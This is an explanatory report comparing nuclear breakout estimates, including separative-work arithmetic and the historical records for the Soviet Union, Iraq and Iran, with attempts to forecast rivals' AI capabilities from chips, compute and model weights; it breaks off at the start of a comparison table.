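# Fissile-material and breakout analogies in forecasting rivals' AI capabilities

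## The comparison and the terms it uses

Nuclear analysts estimate how soon a state could have the material for a bomb from its uranium stock and its enrichment centrifuges. Some AI researchers and officials propose a similar method for artificial intelligence. They would count a rival's specialised chips, work out how much computing the chips can do, and derive the date by which the rival could have a system with a given capability. Suppose a government analyst must say when a rival state will have an AI system that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. She has customs records, satellite pictures of data centres and a rough figure for the rival's own chip production. Her colleague on the nuclear desk uses similar evidence about centrifuges to produce an estimate in weeks or months. Can she produce such an estimate from her evidence about chips?

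The comparison appears in debates about how much delay export controls on chips cause, and in treaty proposals, where the question is how much warning the parties would have if one of them cheated. Writers on deterrence also use it. They imagine states holding back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, which requires each state to know how long it can safely wait before acting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists as an open question how long an actor would need to make AI chips domestically, build a data centre or reach a particular level of model capability.

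The main rival in this literature is China. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at more than two-thirds. A Chinese analyst could apply the same arithmetic to American chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a US–China pause in AI development, considers a secret advance by the leading country as well as by the follower.

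### Fissile material and nuclear breakout

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. In that reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, the two most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Neither occurs naturally in usable form. Plutonium occurs only in traces, so states make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and separating the plutonium from the spent fuel. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile.

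Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Enrichment is usually done with gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms from the slightly heavier ones. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them.

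Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% uranium-235 comes in the early stages, even though 5% seems far from 90%. In natural uranium, about seven of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235. Reaching 5% means removing about 860 of the other atoms. Going from 5% to 20% means removing another 105, and going from 20% to 90% only about 27 more. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, and the standard measure of effort, the separative work unit (SWU), uses a more complicated formula than a count of atoms, but the pattern holds. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts the work of reaching 20% at about nine-tenths of the work of reaching 90%. A state with a stock of partly enriched uranium has therefore done most of the enrichment work needed for 90% before deciding whether to build a bomb.

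Analysts usually take their figure for the amount of material a bomb requires from the IAEA. Its "significant quantity" is the amount of nuclear material from which the making of one explosive device cannot be excluded: 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, rejects the common reading of it as the minimum a bomb needs. Even this nuclear threshold is partly a convention. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore adds that adopting 4 kg would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, at a cost that makes the number politically charged.

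Nuclear breakout time is the shortest time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, once it decides to. It depends on the state's enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment level of its uranium stockpile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped all three to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least a decade. By May 2025, years after the United States had left the deal and Iran had stopped observing the caps, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated breakout time at "probably less than one week".

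After that week, Iran would have had the material only as a gas. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* lists the remaining steps: turning the gas into powder and the powder into a metal core, assembling the other components, and fitting the weapon to a missile or other means of delivery. US intelligence agencies estimated in the same period, before the strikes of June 2025, that the whole process of building a bomb would take around three to six months, according to two unnamed sources in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Analysts still focus on the material because producing it is arguably the hardest and most expensive step, and because the later work is easier to hide.

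### Chips, compute and models

The AI systems in this report are neural networks, programs that learn from data. During training, the developer feeds a network very large amounts of text, images or other material, and the network's internal numbers, called model weights, change until it performs well. Running the model, or "inference", means applying those weights to new questions. A developer can run many copies at once, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

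Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Analysts quote compute either as a total, in FLOP, or as a rate, in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. The size of a training run is a total. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days if none of them ever stood idle.

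Chips differ in speed, so analysts add up a mixed stock by converting it to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing performance. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The conversion does not account for other differences between chips, such as memory.

More compute generally yields a more capable model, but better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The rate at which they do so is called algorithmic efficiency. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. Its inventors used about as much data and compute as others had before them, but the design greatly increased what developers could achieve with both. No comparable discovery would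 make 5 kg of uranium-235 as useful as 25 kg.

A developer can also save effort through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The developer puts questions to the other model, collects the answers and uses them as training data. Gan's model includes a broader term for knowledge that passes from the leading country to the follower. In its main example, that flow accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The percentage follows from assumed inputs, and nobody has measured it. If it were roughly right, an analyst who looked only at the follower's chips would miss most of what drives its progress.

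### The form of a breakout estimate

For bombs and for AI alike, the estimate takes three steps.

1. **Count the scarce input.** In the nuclear case this means centrifuges and stocks of uranium. For AI the usual candidate is chips. Sastry and colleagues, who compare compute with uranium in an appendix, argue that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that come from a very concentrated supply chain. Among the possible uses of compute figures they include estimating what AI capabilities an actor has now and will have later.

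2. **Convert the count into time to a threshold.** In the simplest case the time is the amount still needed divided by the rate of production. If the threshold is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the 10,000 chips of the earlier example get there in about 116 days. The division is trivial and the difficulty lies in the rate. In mid-2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time ran from three to six months, although inspectors had been reporting on the programme for years. The Arms Control Association traced the spread to uncertainty about the performance of Iran's newer centrifuges and about the mix of enrichment levels in its stockpile.

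3. **Treat the threshold as the milestone that matters.** One significant quantity stands for "a bomb", and a training run of a certain size, or a certain score on a test, stands for "a dangerous AI system". The substitution can be poor even in the nuclear case. The Arms Control Association thinks it very unlikely that Iran would accept the consequences of breakout for the sake of a single untested weapon, and a plan for several would need more material and more time.

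A forecast date can move by years just because the forecaster chooses a different milestone. In 1999 the US intelligence community revised its estimate of when new missile powers could threaten American territory. It dated the threat from a missile's first successful flight test, whereas earlier estimates had generally used deployment. Walpole (2000), in *Statement for the Record to the Senate Subcommittee on International Security*, said this change made the projected dates a few years earlier.

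Klyman and Piliero accept the counting step for AI. They write that chips are a finite physical input, as enrichment is for a bomb. Their doubts concern what happens after someone has built the model, since software spreads in a way that warheads do not, and many models one generation behind the best are free to download. If a downloadable model already has a capability, a rival needs only enough chips to run that model, so the compute it could muster for training doesn't affect whether it can get that capability.

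AI breakout time, by analogy with the nuclear term, is the shortest time an actor needs to go from the AI capability it has, or is permitted, to a specified higher capability. It differs from capability lag, which is the time between when the leader first reaches a level of performance and when the rival does. An analyst who knows the lag therefore cannot assume that it equals the breakout time. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing, because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

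### Minimum times and forecasts

A breakout time is a minimum. It supports the claim that "they could have it by March", provided the state decides to go ahead, nothing important breaks, and the analyst has counted everything. Forecasting that "they will have it by March" also requires a view of the rival's intentions, priorities and competence.

Readers easily mistake a minimum time for a forecast, as American estimates of foreign missiles in the late 1990s show. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, later defence secretary, reported that North Korea and Iran would be able to inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means. This was a minimum time, counted from a decision. But the report also described both countries as already pursuing such missiles, and according to Thielmann, in *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, this left a strong impression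 that the five years had begun. By the summer of 2003 neither country had flight-tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one.

Thielmann calls the report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise", but his own tentative conclusion is more careful. He says the commission misjudged these states' intentions, their speed, or possibly both. He cannot be more definite because events cannot easily refute an estimate of minimum time. If a state never decided to go ahead, the five-year figure might still have been sound. A claim that a state "could" have a capability by some date is therefore harder to score than a forecast that it will, since a miss can always be put down to the state's choice not to try.

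Walpole's analysts tried to give both judgments in the 1999 estimate. He explained that they had asked when a country could acquire an intercontinental missile and, separately, when it was likely to. They disagreed more about the likely date because it depended on more variables. They judged, for example, that Iraq could test such a missile between 2001 and 2005 but was not likely to. Even so, some of the analysts worried that the prominence given to what countries "could" develop lent too much credence to implausible outcomes, a concern that the Carnegie Endowment (1999) noted was recorded in the estimate.

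An estimate meant as a minimum can also be too long. The one-year estimate for Iran was based on Iran using its declared plants, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the US government had long thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. With a secret plant, the true time would have been shorter than the estimate. Uncounted chips or stolen model weights would likewise make an AI estimate too long.

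The figure an official needs depends on the purpose. The negotiators of the Iran deal wanted a minimum, because the one-year breakout time was meant to give other governments time to respond if Iran moved towards a weapon, so the negotiators had to plan for Iran's fastest route. An official deciding how much to spend over ten years on defences against a rival's AI would find a forecast with probabilities more useful.

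AI also complicates the condition "once it decides to". A state that enriches uranium only for reactors has not broken out, and a decision to go further would be a separate event. Outside a treaty, there may be no such event in AI, because Barnett and Scher observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are already openly trying to build systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. The difference between the minimum and the forecast then depends largely on how the rival divides its chips. The same hardware can serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, and in Gan's example a laboratory going at full speed uses half of its compute to make its models more capable. An analyst who assigns every chip in the country to a single training run has calculated a minimum. To turn that into a forecast, she needs to know how much the chips' owners value the other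 uses.

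## How nuclear breakout is estimated and how the estimates fared

Analysts estimate a breakout time for uranium by dividing the enrichment work needed for one bomb's material by the work the state's centrifuges can do in a year. The arithmetic is exact and easy to repeat. Most of the historical errors came from the figures analysts used in estimates of this kind, or from how they and their readers interpreted the result.

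### The separative-work calculation

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and splits it into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, called the tails. Let F, P and W be the weights of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and let f, p and w be the share of uranium-235 in each. If the plant loses nothing, the weights balance (F = P + W) and so does the uranium-235 (fF = pP + wW). The analyst can use these two equations to work out how much feed a given product needs.

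To measure the effort, she uses a value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235 in a batch and ln is the natural logarithm. The function equals zero for a half-and-half mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238, and it grows as the batch gets purer in either direction. The separative work S is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of the feed:

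S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

S is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one SWU. In an ideally arranged plant, S is proportional to the total gas flow through the machines, and so to the energy and equipment the task requires. Analysts can therefore use the same unit for the size of a task and the capacity of a plant.

The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing this from natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, with 0.3% left in the tails, takes 6,062 kg of feed and leaves 6,035 kg of tails. The values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, so the separative work is 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU.

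A state that starts from uranium already enriched to 60% and accepts tails of 20% needs only 48.6 kg of feed. With V(0.6) = 0.081 and V(0.2) = 0.832, the work is 49 + 17 − 4, or about 62 SWU. Making that much 60% uranium from natural uranium would have taken about 6,100 SWU, so a state that holds it has already done about 99% of the work.

The other number in the division is enrichment capacity. The 2015 deal limited Iran for ten years to 5,060 operating centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. It also capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to that level, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. An IR-1 does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so the permitted machines could together do about 4,550 SWU a year.

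| Starting material | Final tails | Work for 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 6,062 kg | 0.3% | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| Natural uranium, 8,000 kg | 0.4% | 4,730 SWU | 12.5 months |
| The permitted 3.67% stock, then natural uranium | 0.3% | 4,420 SWU | 11.6 months |
| 60% uranium, 49 kg | 20% | 62 SWU | 5 days |

The first three results lie on either side of the deal's one-year target. The third, which is the closest to what the deal allowed Iran to keep, is within a couple of weeks of a year. The match is partly luck. If each IR-1 did only 0.7 SWU a year, the 14 months in the first row would become 18. The division also leaves out the time operators would need to rearrange the machines for higher enrichment. But the deal left Iran's surplus centrifuges in monitored storage, and putting them back to work would have shortened every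 figure in the table.

The first two rows show that a state can break out faster by using more uranium. If Iran had extracted less of the uranium-235 from each tonne of feed, it would have used about two more tonnes of natural uranium and finished about seven weeks sooner. To estimate the minimum breakout time, an analyst therefore also needs to know how much unenriched uranium the state has.

The limits on the stockpile mattered as much as the limit on centrifuges. The IAEA glossary table that Moore reproduces sets the significant quantity for uranium enriched to less than 20% at 75 kg of uranium-235. Iran's permitted stock contained about 7.4 kg. Without that cap, Iran could have stayed within the centrifuge limit and still done most of the enrichment work for a bomb by stockpiling reactor fuel.

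### What the calculation leaves out

The result is the time needed to produce 27.8 kg of weapons-grade uranium gas. It excludes the later work of building a weapon and a means of delivering it. It also assumes that the centrifuges run at their rated speed, that the engineers are competent and that someone has ordered the breakout.

Secret plants are the most damaging omission from breakout estimates, and the same formula shows when they matter most. To produce material for one bomb within three months at a secret site, Iran would need about 24,000 IR-1 centrifuges if it started from natural uranium, nearly five times as many as the deal allowed it to run, but fewer than 300 if it started from uranium enriched to 60%. When a state's stock is small and barely enriched, the estimate therefore depends mostly on its declared plants, because a secret plant would have to be enormous to change it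 much. Once the state has a stock of highly enriched uranium, even a small secret plant can determine how soon it could have enough material for a bomb.

### The first Soviet bomb

In the late 1940s American analysts also used the supply of a scarce material, in their case uranium ore, to estimate when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb. That bomb used plutonium, and the supply of uranium limited how many reactors the Soviet Union could run to make plutonium. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the resulting estimates through the files of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which was responsible for the American government's best judgment on the date.

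In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and a bomb before 1951 almost out of the question. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

The analysts were confident because prewar surveys showed no rich uranium deposits in the Soviet Union. Much of the ore there contained only 1–2% uranium, while the United States had a near-monopoly of ore with 50% or more. Washington and London had also bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment, and a report of March 1948 relied heavily on the assumption that these controls were working. The analysts used the American timetable to convert the supposed state of the Soviet programme into a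 date. They reasoned that if the Soviets had a small experimental reactor in 1947, they were where the United States had been in December 1942.

Evidence against the uranium count had reached the office well before the test. In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant had begun making very pure calcium. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while total American production was 3–5 tons a year. Pure calcium can be used to separate uranium metal from ore, and nobody could suggest a non-nuclear use for so much of it. American analysts calculated that the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Shipping documents later showed a consignment going to a Soviet uranium plant.

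In their report of June 1947, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they gave more weight to prewar geological surveys, argued that the known uranium reserves could not support a project of that size, and concluded that the programme was going badly. By 1946, the Soviet Union had begun mining deposits in the Urals that did not appear in the surveys. The ore was poor by American standards but good enough to use.

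Steury gives several reasons for the mistake. The analysts were mostly physicists and engineers, who may have trusted survey data more than a spy's report. They gave no weight to Soviet espionage inside the American project, and still believed in 1950 that it had yielded nothing. By using the American timetable, they also ignored a large Soviet advantage, the certainty that a bomb could work. The office had other worries, and none of its roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt with the Soviet bomb alone. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed the mistake on estimates of Soviet ore that rested entirely on geological reasoning.

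The June 1947 report had named January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit", assuming that the Soviets moved as fast as the Americans had. The Soviet test came four months before that date, ten months before the later minimum of mid-1950, and almost four years before the date the office called most probable. A few weeks after the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, denied that it had taken the agency by surprise, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. His denial is hard to accept even on the most generous reading, because an estimate of minimum time fails when a state beats it, and the Soviet Union beat both of the office's minimum dates.

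Still, the uranium count was more accurate than some of the guesses made without it. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, and that President Truman thought they never would. British intelligence also based its estimate on uranium, and its forecast of January 1951 was closer than the CIA's.

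An analyst who counts a rival's chips under export controls is in a similar position to the CIA's analysts. She knows what the controls should have kept out, and may estimate the rival's supply as if they had succeeded. As the calcium shows, a separate measurement of a second input could correct her estimate if the rival is buying far more of that input than the estimate would explain.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the aluminium tubes

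Counting failed in Iraq in the 1980s for a different reason, which was that nobody was counting at the right sites. The IAEA and Western intelligence services learned of Iraq's large secret weapons project only at the end of the Gulf War in 1991, according to *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans 2013). Iraq's main route to enriched uranium used large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped as wasteful. Inspectors had been checking Iraq's declared nuclear material, and even a perfectly accurate check could have missed the electromagnets.

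Hymans argues that many observers overreacted in 1991 when they concluded that Saddam Hussein had been within months of a bomb. After nearly a decade of work and about a billion dollars, Iraq had made only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. In 1997 the IAEA judged that an undisturbed programme might have produced a bomb from Iraq's own material in 1994 at the earliest, and Hymans thinks even that date is too early.

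He also describes a crash programme that tests the breakout idea directly. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq tried to make a single bomb within a few months from highly enriched uranium it already had, which France and Russia had supplied in the 1970s. An estimate based on material alone would have put Iraq close to a bomb, but the project ran into technical trouble and made almost no progress.

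The surprise of 1991 left American officials afraid of missing something again, and Hymans considers this fear a key reason for the invasion of 2003. The fear was also the background to the best-known misreading of a nuclear purchase. In 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that the tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes better suited to artillery rockets. After the invasion, American investigators found no revived enrichment programme, and their evidence on the tubes pointed to rockets.

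The analysts counted the tubes roughly correctly but misjudged what they were for. The tubes could serve two purposes, as most advanced chips can, and analysts who already believed that Iraq wanted a bomb chose the purpose that fitted that belief. A more accurate count would not have helped, because they needed to know what the buyer was making. The best evidence of that was the engineering detail that the Energy Department's specialists relied on.

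Analysts can identify a country's equipment correctly and still overestimate what it can produce. In 1997 Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial centrifuge plant from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, and it also obtained a bomb design. When inspectors came for the equipment after Libya gave up the programme in 2003, much of it was still in its packing crates. Multiplying the number of centrifuges by their rated output would have overstated Libya's enrichment capacity.

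### Iran

The method's longest trial was in Iran, and for most of that time inspectors in the country supplied the figures. Iran's programme dated from the mid-1980s. According to Hymans, Israeli intelligence postponed its earliest date for an Iranian bomb to 2015 or 2016 in January 2013. He added that Israel's services admitted they tended to raise false alarms about Iran.

The 2015 nuclear deal gave the breakout calculation an official role, and estimates then changed much as the formula predicts. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran installed more and better centrifuges and enriched its uranium further. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's senior policy official, told Congress in February 2023 that the time Iran needed to produce material for one bomb had fallen from about twelve months to about twelve days. By May 2025, American intelligence estimated it at less than a week.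 The table above gives five days starting from 60% uranium, even with only the centrifuges the deal allowed.

Iran thus spent more than two years within about two weeks of having the material for a bomb, and there is no public evidence that it built one in that time. An official who read "twelve days" as a forecast would have been repeatedly wrong from early 2023 onwards, but governments could still use the figure as a minimum to work out how often inspectors had to visit. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes the inspections before June 2025 as nearly daily, which was frequent enough for a breakout time of a few days.

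Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in later that month. Before the strikes, the IAEA had put Iran's stock of 60% uranium at 440.9 kg. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported in November 2025 that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, though he added that it did not mean Iran had one. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half times the 25 kg counted as one bomb's worth. With tails of 20%, Iran would get nine bombs' worth out of it. To get ten, it would have to lower the tails to about 9%, which would take about 76 SWU per bomb instead of 62.

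No inspector has been able to check the stock since the strikes. By mid-2026 the IAEA was describing a "loss of continuity of knowledge". Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?* explains the term as an interruption so long that inspectors can no longer vouch for where the material is or what condition it is in. Each inspection builds on the last, so when inspectors return they will have to redo much of the count.

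The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 shows that few of the inputs remain. The agency could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or of a further 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower levels of enrichment, The Business Times reported. A second war, which began in February 2026, had brought more attacks on nuclear sites. Iran had let inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant in September but no other key facility. The agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, which officials should not read as a finding that it had.

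Iran's enrichment capacity is now as uncertain as its uranium stock. The strikes of 2025 destroyed or badly damaged its other enrichment plants, but Iran had declared one at Isfahan that inspectors have never entered. They had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a widespread impression that the highly enriched uranium had not moved from near that site.

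An analyst can still calculate Iran's breakout time, but she now has to assume how much uranium and how many centrifuges Iran can use. If Iran can reach its 60% uranium and has a few hundred working centrifuges, it would need months at most to produce enough material for one bomb. If the uranium lies under rubble or the centrifuges are gone, it could take far longer. The same formula gave a useful estimate of about a year in 2015 because inspectors then knew how much uranium and how many centrifuges Iran had at its declared sites.

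### How often the estimates were wrong

Individual cases attract attention because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often estimates fail. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount tried to be more systematic in *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper they later developed into a 2014 article. The paper covers American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. They attributed the errors mainly to policy, and less to culture, organisations and institutions.

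Koch's *Weapons grade* (2010) reports the count as Montgomery gave it some years later, with overestimates in nine of the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery's main concern was that the assessments followed policy. In the 1990s, when Washington was talking to North Korea, American analysts described a small plutonium programme. After relations worsened in the early 2000s, they warned of a second programme based on centrifuges. Montgomery considered this doubtful, since buying centrifuges does not prove that a state has a developed enrichment programme.

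Later evidence weakened the North Korean example. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The 2002 warnings may still have exaggerated how far the work had got by then. But the episode shows that these estimates are hard to score, because a judgment that first looks exaggerated can later look like early warning. With only 16 cases, reclassifying two or three would change the overall result.

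Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Good Authority in 2018. He compared American, British, and East and West German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War. By his calculation, the American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and the continental European ones about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. He treats the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 as a major exception.

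The two studies probably disagree partly because of their samples. Montgomery and Mount chose states thought to have tried for a bomb and gave each country's record a single verdict. Bollfrass scored individual assessments, which probably included many easy ones, such as a correct judgment that a country was doing nothing suspicious. He also concentrated on the Cold War, whereas several overestimates Montgomery cites come from its end or later. Anyone quoting an error rate for nuclear intelligence therefore has to say which countries, years and judgments it covers. Neither study isolates the part of the estimate that comes from counting material, so neither can show whether better counts would have prevented the errors.

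According to a 1965 British estimate, India could test a nuclear device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. Bollfrass quotes this estimate in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (2021), a comparison of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, and considers it an overstatement. Indian scientists formally restarted work on a device in 1972 and tested it in May 1974, so the work took about two years even after seven more years of preparation.

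The British were no better at judging intent. In 1969 they judged that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India's test came five years and four months later, so the forecast was literally correct but of little use to anyone who relied on it. Later in 1969 they thought it unlikely that India would start a weapons programme in the next five years, but the test took place within that period. Bollfrass found that more information about a country's intentions did not by itself make assessments more accurate. He also found that agencies did not habitually exaggerate the danger unless they expected an arms race, a condition that present assessments of Chinese and American AI would easily meet.

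### Management and delay

Hymans argues that weapons projects can be delayed for reasons that a count of fissile material would not reveal. He lists 17 "dedicated" projects, those with a clear commitment to a bomb at the highest political level. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after an average of about seven years. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about 17 years on average. If technical difficulty or access to parts had determined the pace, the later projects should have been faster, because over those decades much of the science had become public and equipment had become available on the black market.

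Hymans attributes the difference to how the projects were managed. In his account, the successful projects left scientists and engineers in control of their own work. The later ones mostly took place in states where a single leader could override technical judgment, and the more such a leader wanted the bomb, the more he interfered. China is the hardest case for him to explain. It was poor, isolated and under Mao's rule, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who put expertise above political loyalty. He argues that if the project had only kept to schedule, the Cultural Revolution would probably have wrecked it.

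Hymans argues that treaties and export controls did not cause the slowdown, because they were feeble until the early 1990s, when it was already well under way. He also rejects poverty as the cause, because the states that failed had a higher average income per head at the start of their projects than the states that succeeded.

His argument has weaknesses that he does not fully resolve. Seventeen cases is a small sample, and the early group includes the world's leading scientific powers. War and diplomacy ended some of the later projects, so not every failure shows that the engineers could not have finished. The argument may also be circular, because a historian who knows that a project failed will find bad management more easily than one who doesn't.

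Iran's later progress also limits the thesis. In 2013 Hymans could cite Iran's extremely slow technical progress as support. By 2023 Iran had mastered enrichment and was days away from being able to produce enough material for a bomb, so mismanagement no longer explained why it had none. Hymans was right that there was time for diplomacy, and the nuclear deal followed in 2015. But poor management only delayed Iran's enrichment programme, and a government that relied on it as a lasting barrier would have been mistaken.

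Hymans's evidence matters a great deal for forecasts, but less for estimates of minimum time, which assume competence by definition. An analyst in 1975 who expected new projects to take seven years, as the earlier ones had, would have been about ten years too early for the three that succeeded and wrong altogether about most of the others. The CIA had also based its timetable on a past programme, and its most probable date was almost four years too late. A timetable based on another project can therefore be too early or too late, and counting fissile material doesn't show which.

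### When counting material worked

The method worked best in Iran between 2015 and 2018. Inspectors knew the declared plants, the nuclear deal fixed the number and type of centrifuges, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium was so small that a secret plant would have needed thousands of centrifuges to matter. Governments also needed only an estimate of warning time, not a prediction of what Iran would do.

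Bollfrass's findings support the view that inspectors did much to make estimates more accurate. In his Good Authority article, he reports that stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better intelligence assessments. He argues that inspectors make secret work harder to conceal even when they check only declared sites. He also found that assessments were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes and for those that relied on imports, although one might expect imports to leave a trail.

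A fixed threshold also helped. The significant quantity may be a convention, but it stayed at 25 kg throughout the Iranian dispute, so a change in breakout time from twelve months to twelve days reflected a change in Iran. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had been falling every year by an uncertain percentage, nobody could have told from the breakout time alone how much of the change Iran had caused.

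The estimates failed when one of these supports was missing. In the Soviet and Iraqi cases, analysts did not count the decisive source or process, and measuring the known part more precisely only made them more confident. With the aluminium tubes, they treated a possible use as the intended one. Better measurement can reduce errors in the estimated stock or capacity, as evidence from the Bitterfeld calcium could have done, but it cannot show whether a country has decided to build a bomb. Iran's breakout time fell from a year to a few days, and analysts could not tell from that whether Iran had made the decision.

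## Chips, computing power and model weights compared with fissile material

A breakout estimate for Iran uses three separate quantities: the centrifuges the state has, the separative work they do and the enriched uranium they produce. To apply the method to AI, a forecaster needs a counterpart for each. Sastry and colleagues look for counterparts in an appendix on compute and uranium. In their diagram, mining turns uranium ore into yellowcake, a concentrated uranium powder, and enrichment turns yellowcake into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. On the AI side, fabrication turns raw materials into chips, and training with those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. Each process is long, difficult and expensive, and governments might be able to monitor it.

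In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues compare a chip with a centrifuge and a data centre with an enrichment plant, because chips process the data used in training and are not used up by it. The diagram in their paper places chips beside yellowcake, which could suggest that training consumes them. The footnote matters more to a forecaster than the diagram because it determines what she should calculate.

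### Capacity, work and product

If a chip is like a centrifuge, its speed in FLOP per second corresponds to the centrifuge's rating in SWU per year. The total FLOP of a training run corresponds to the SWU needed for a batch of uranium, and the weights correspond to the enriched uranium. Data correspond to the uranium feed, except that training does not use them up.

Suppose a rival owns 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and export controls have just stopped further deliveries. The leading country has trained a dangerous system with 10²⁶ FLOP, using 20,000 such chips. If chips are like fissile material, the rival has half the chips it needs and cannot build the system until it gets more. If they are like centrifuges, the rival can train the system in about 116 days, compared with 58 for the leader. The forecaster's choice of analogy therefore determines whether the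 embargo is expected to block the rival or slow its training by about two months.

Centrifuges are a better comparison for chips than fissile material is, but having too few chips is still a barrier. With 100 chips, the same run would take almost 32 years.

Treating the weights as the material gives a third answer. A system with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, makes a two-terabyte file, which a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in under five hours. A forecaster cannot infer from the rival's chip count whether or when such a theft will happen.

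Weights can also serve as a starting stock. Iran's 60% enriched uranium had already undergone about 99% of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material. Similarly, a rival that already has a model, or can download one, does not need to repeat the training that produced it. An analyst can calculate exactly how much enrichment work remains for uranium, but has no comparable formula for the work needed to get from an existing model to a more capable one.

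### The comparison by property

| Property | Fissile material | Chips | Model weights | Consequence for a forecast |
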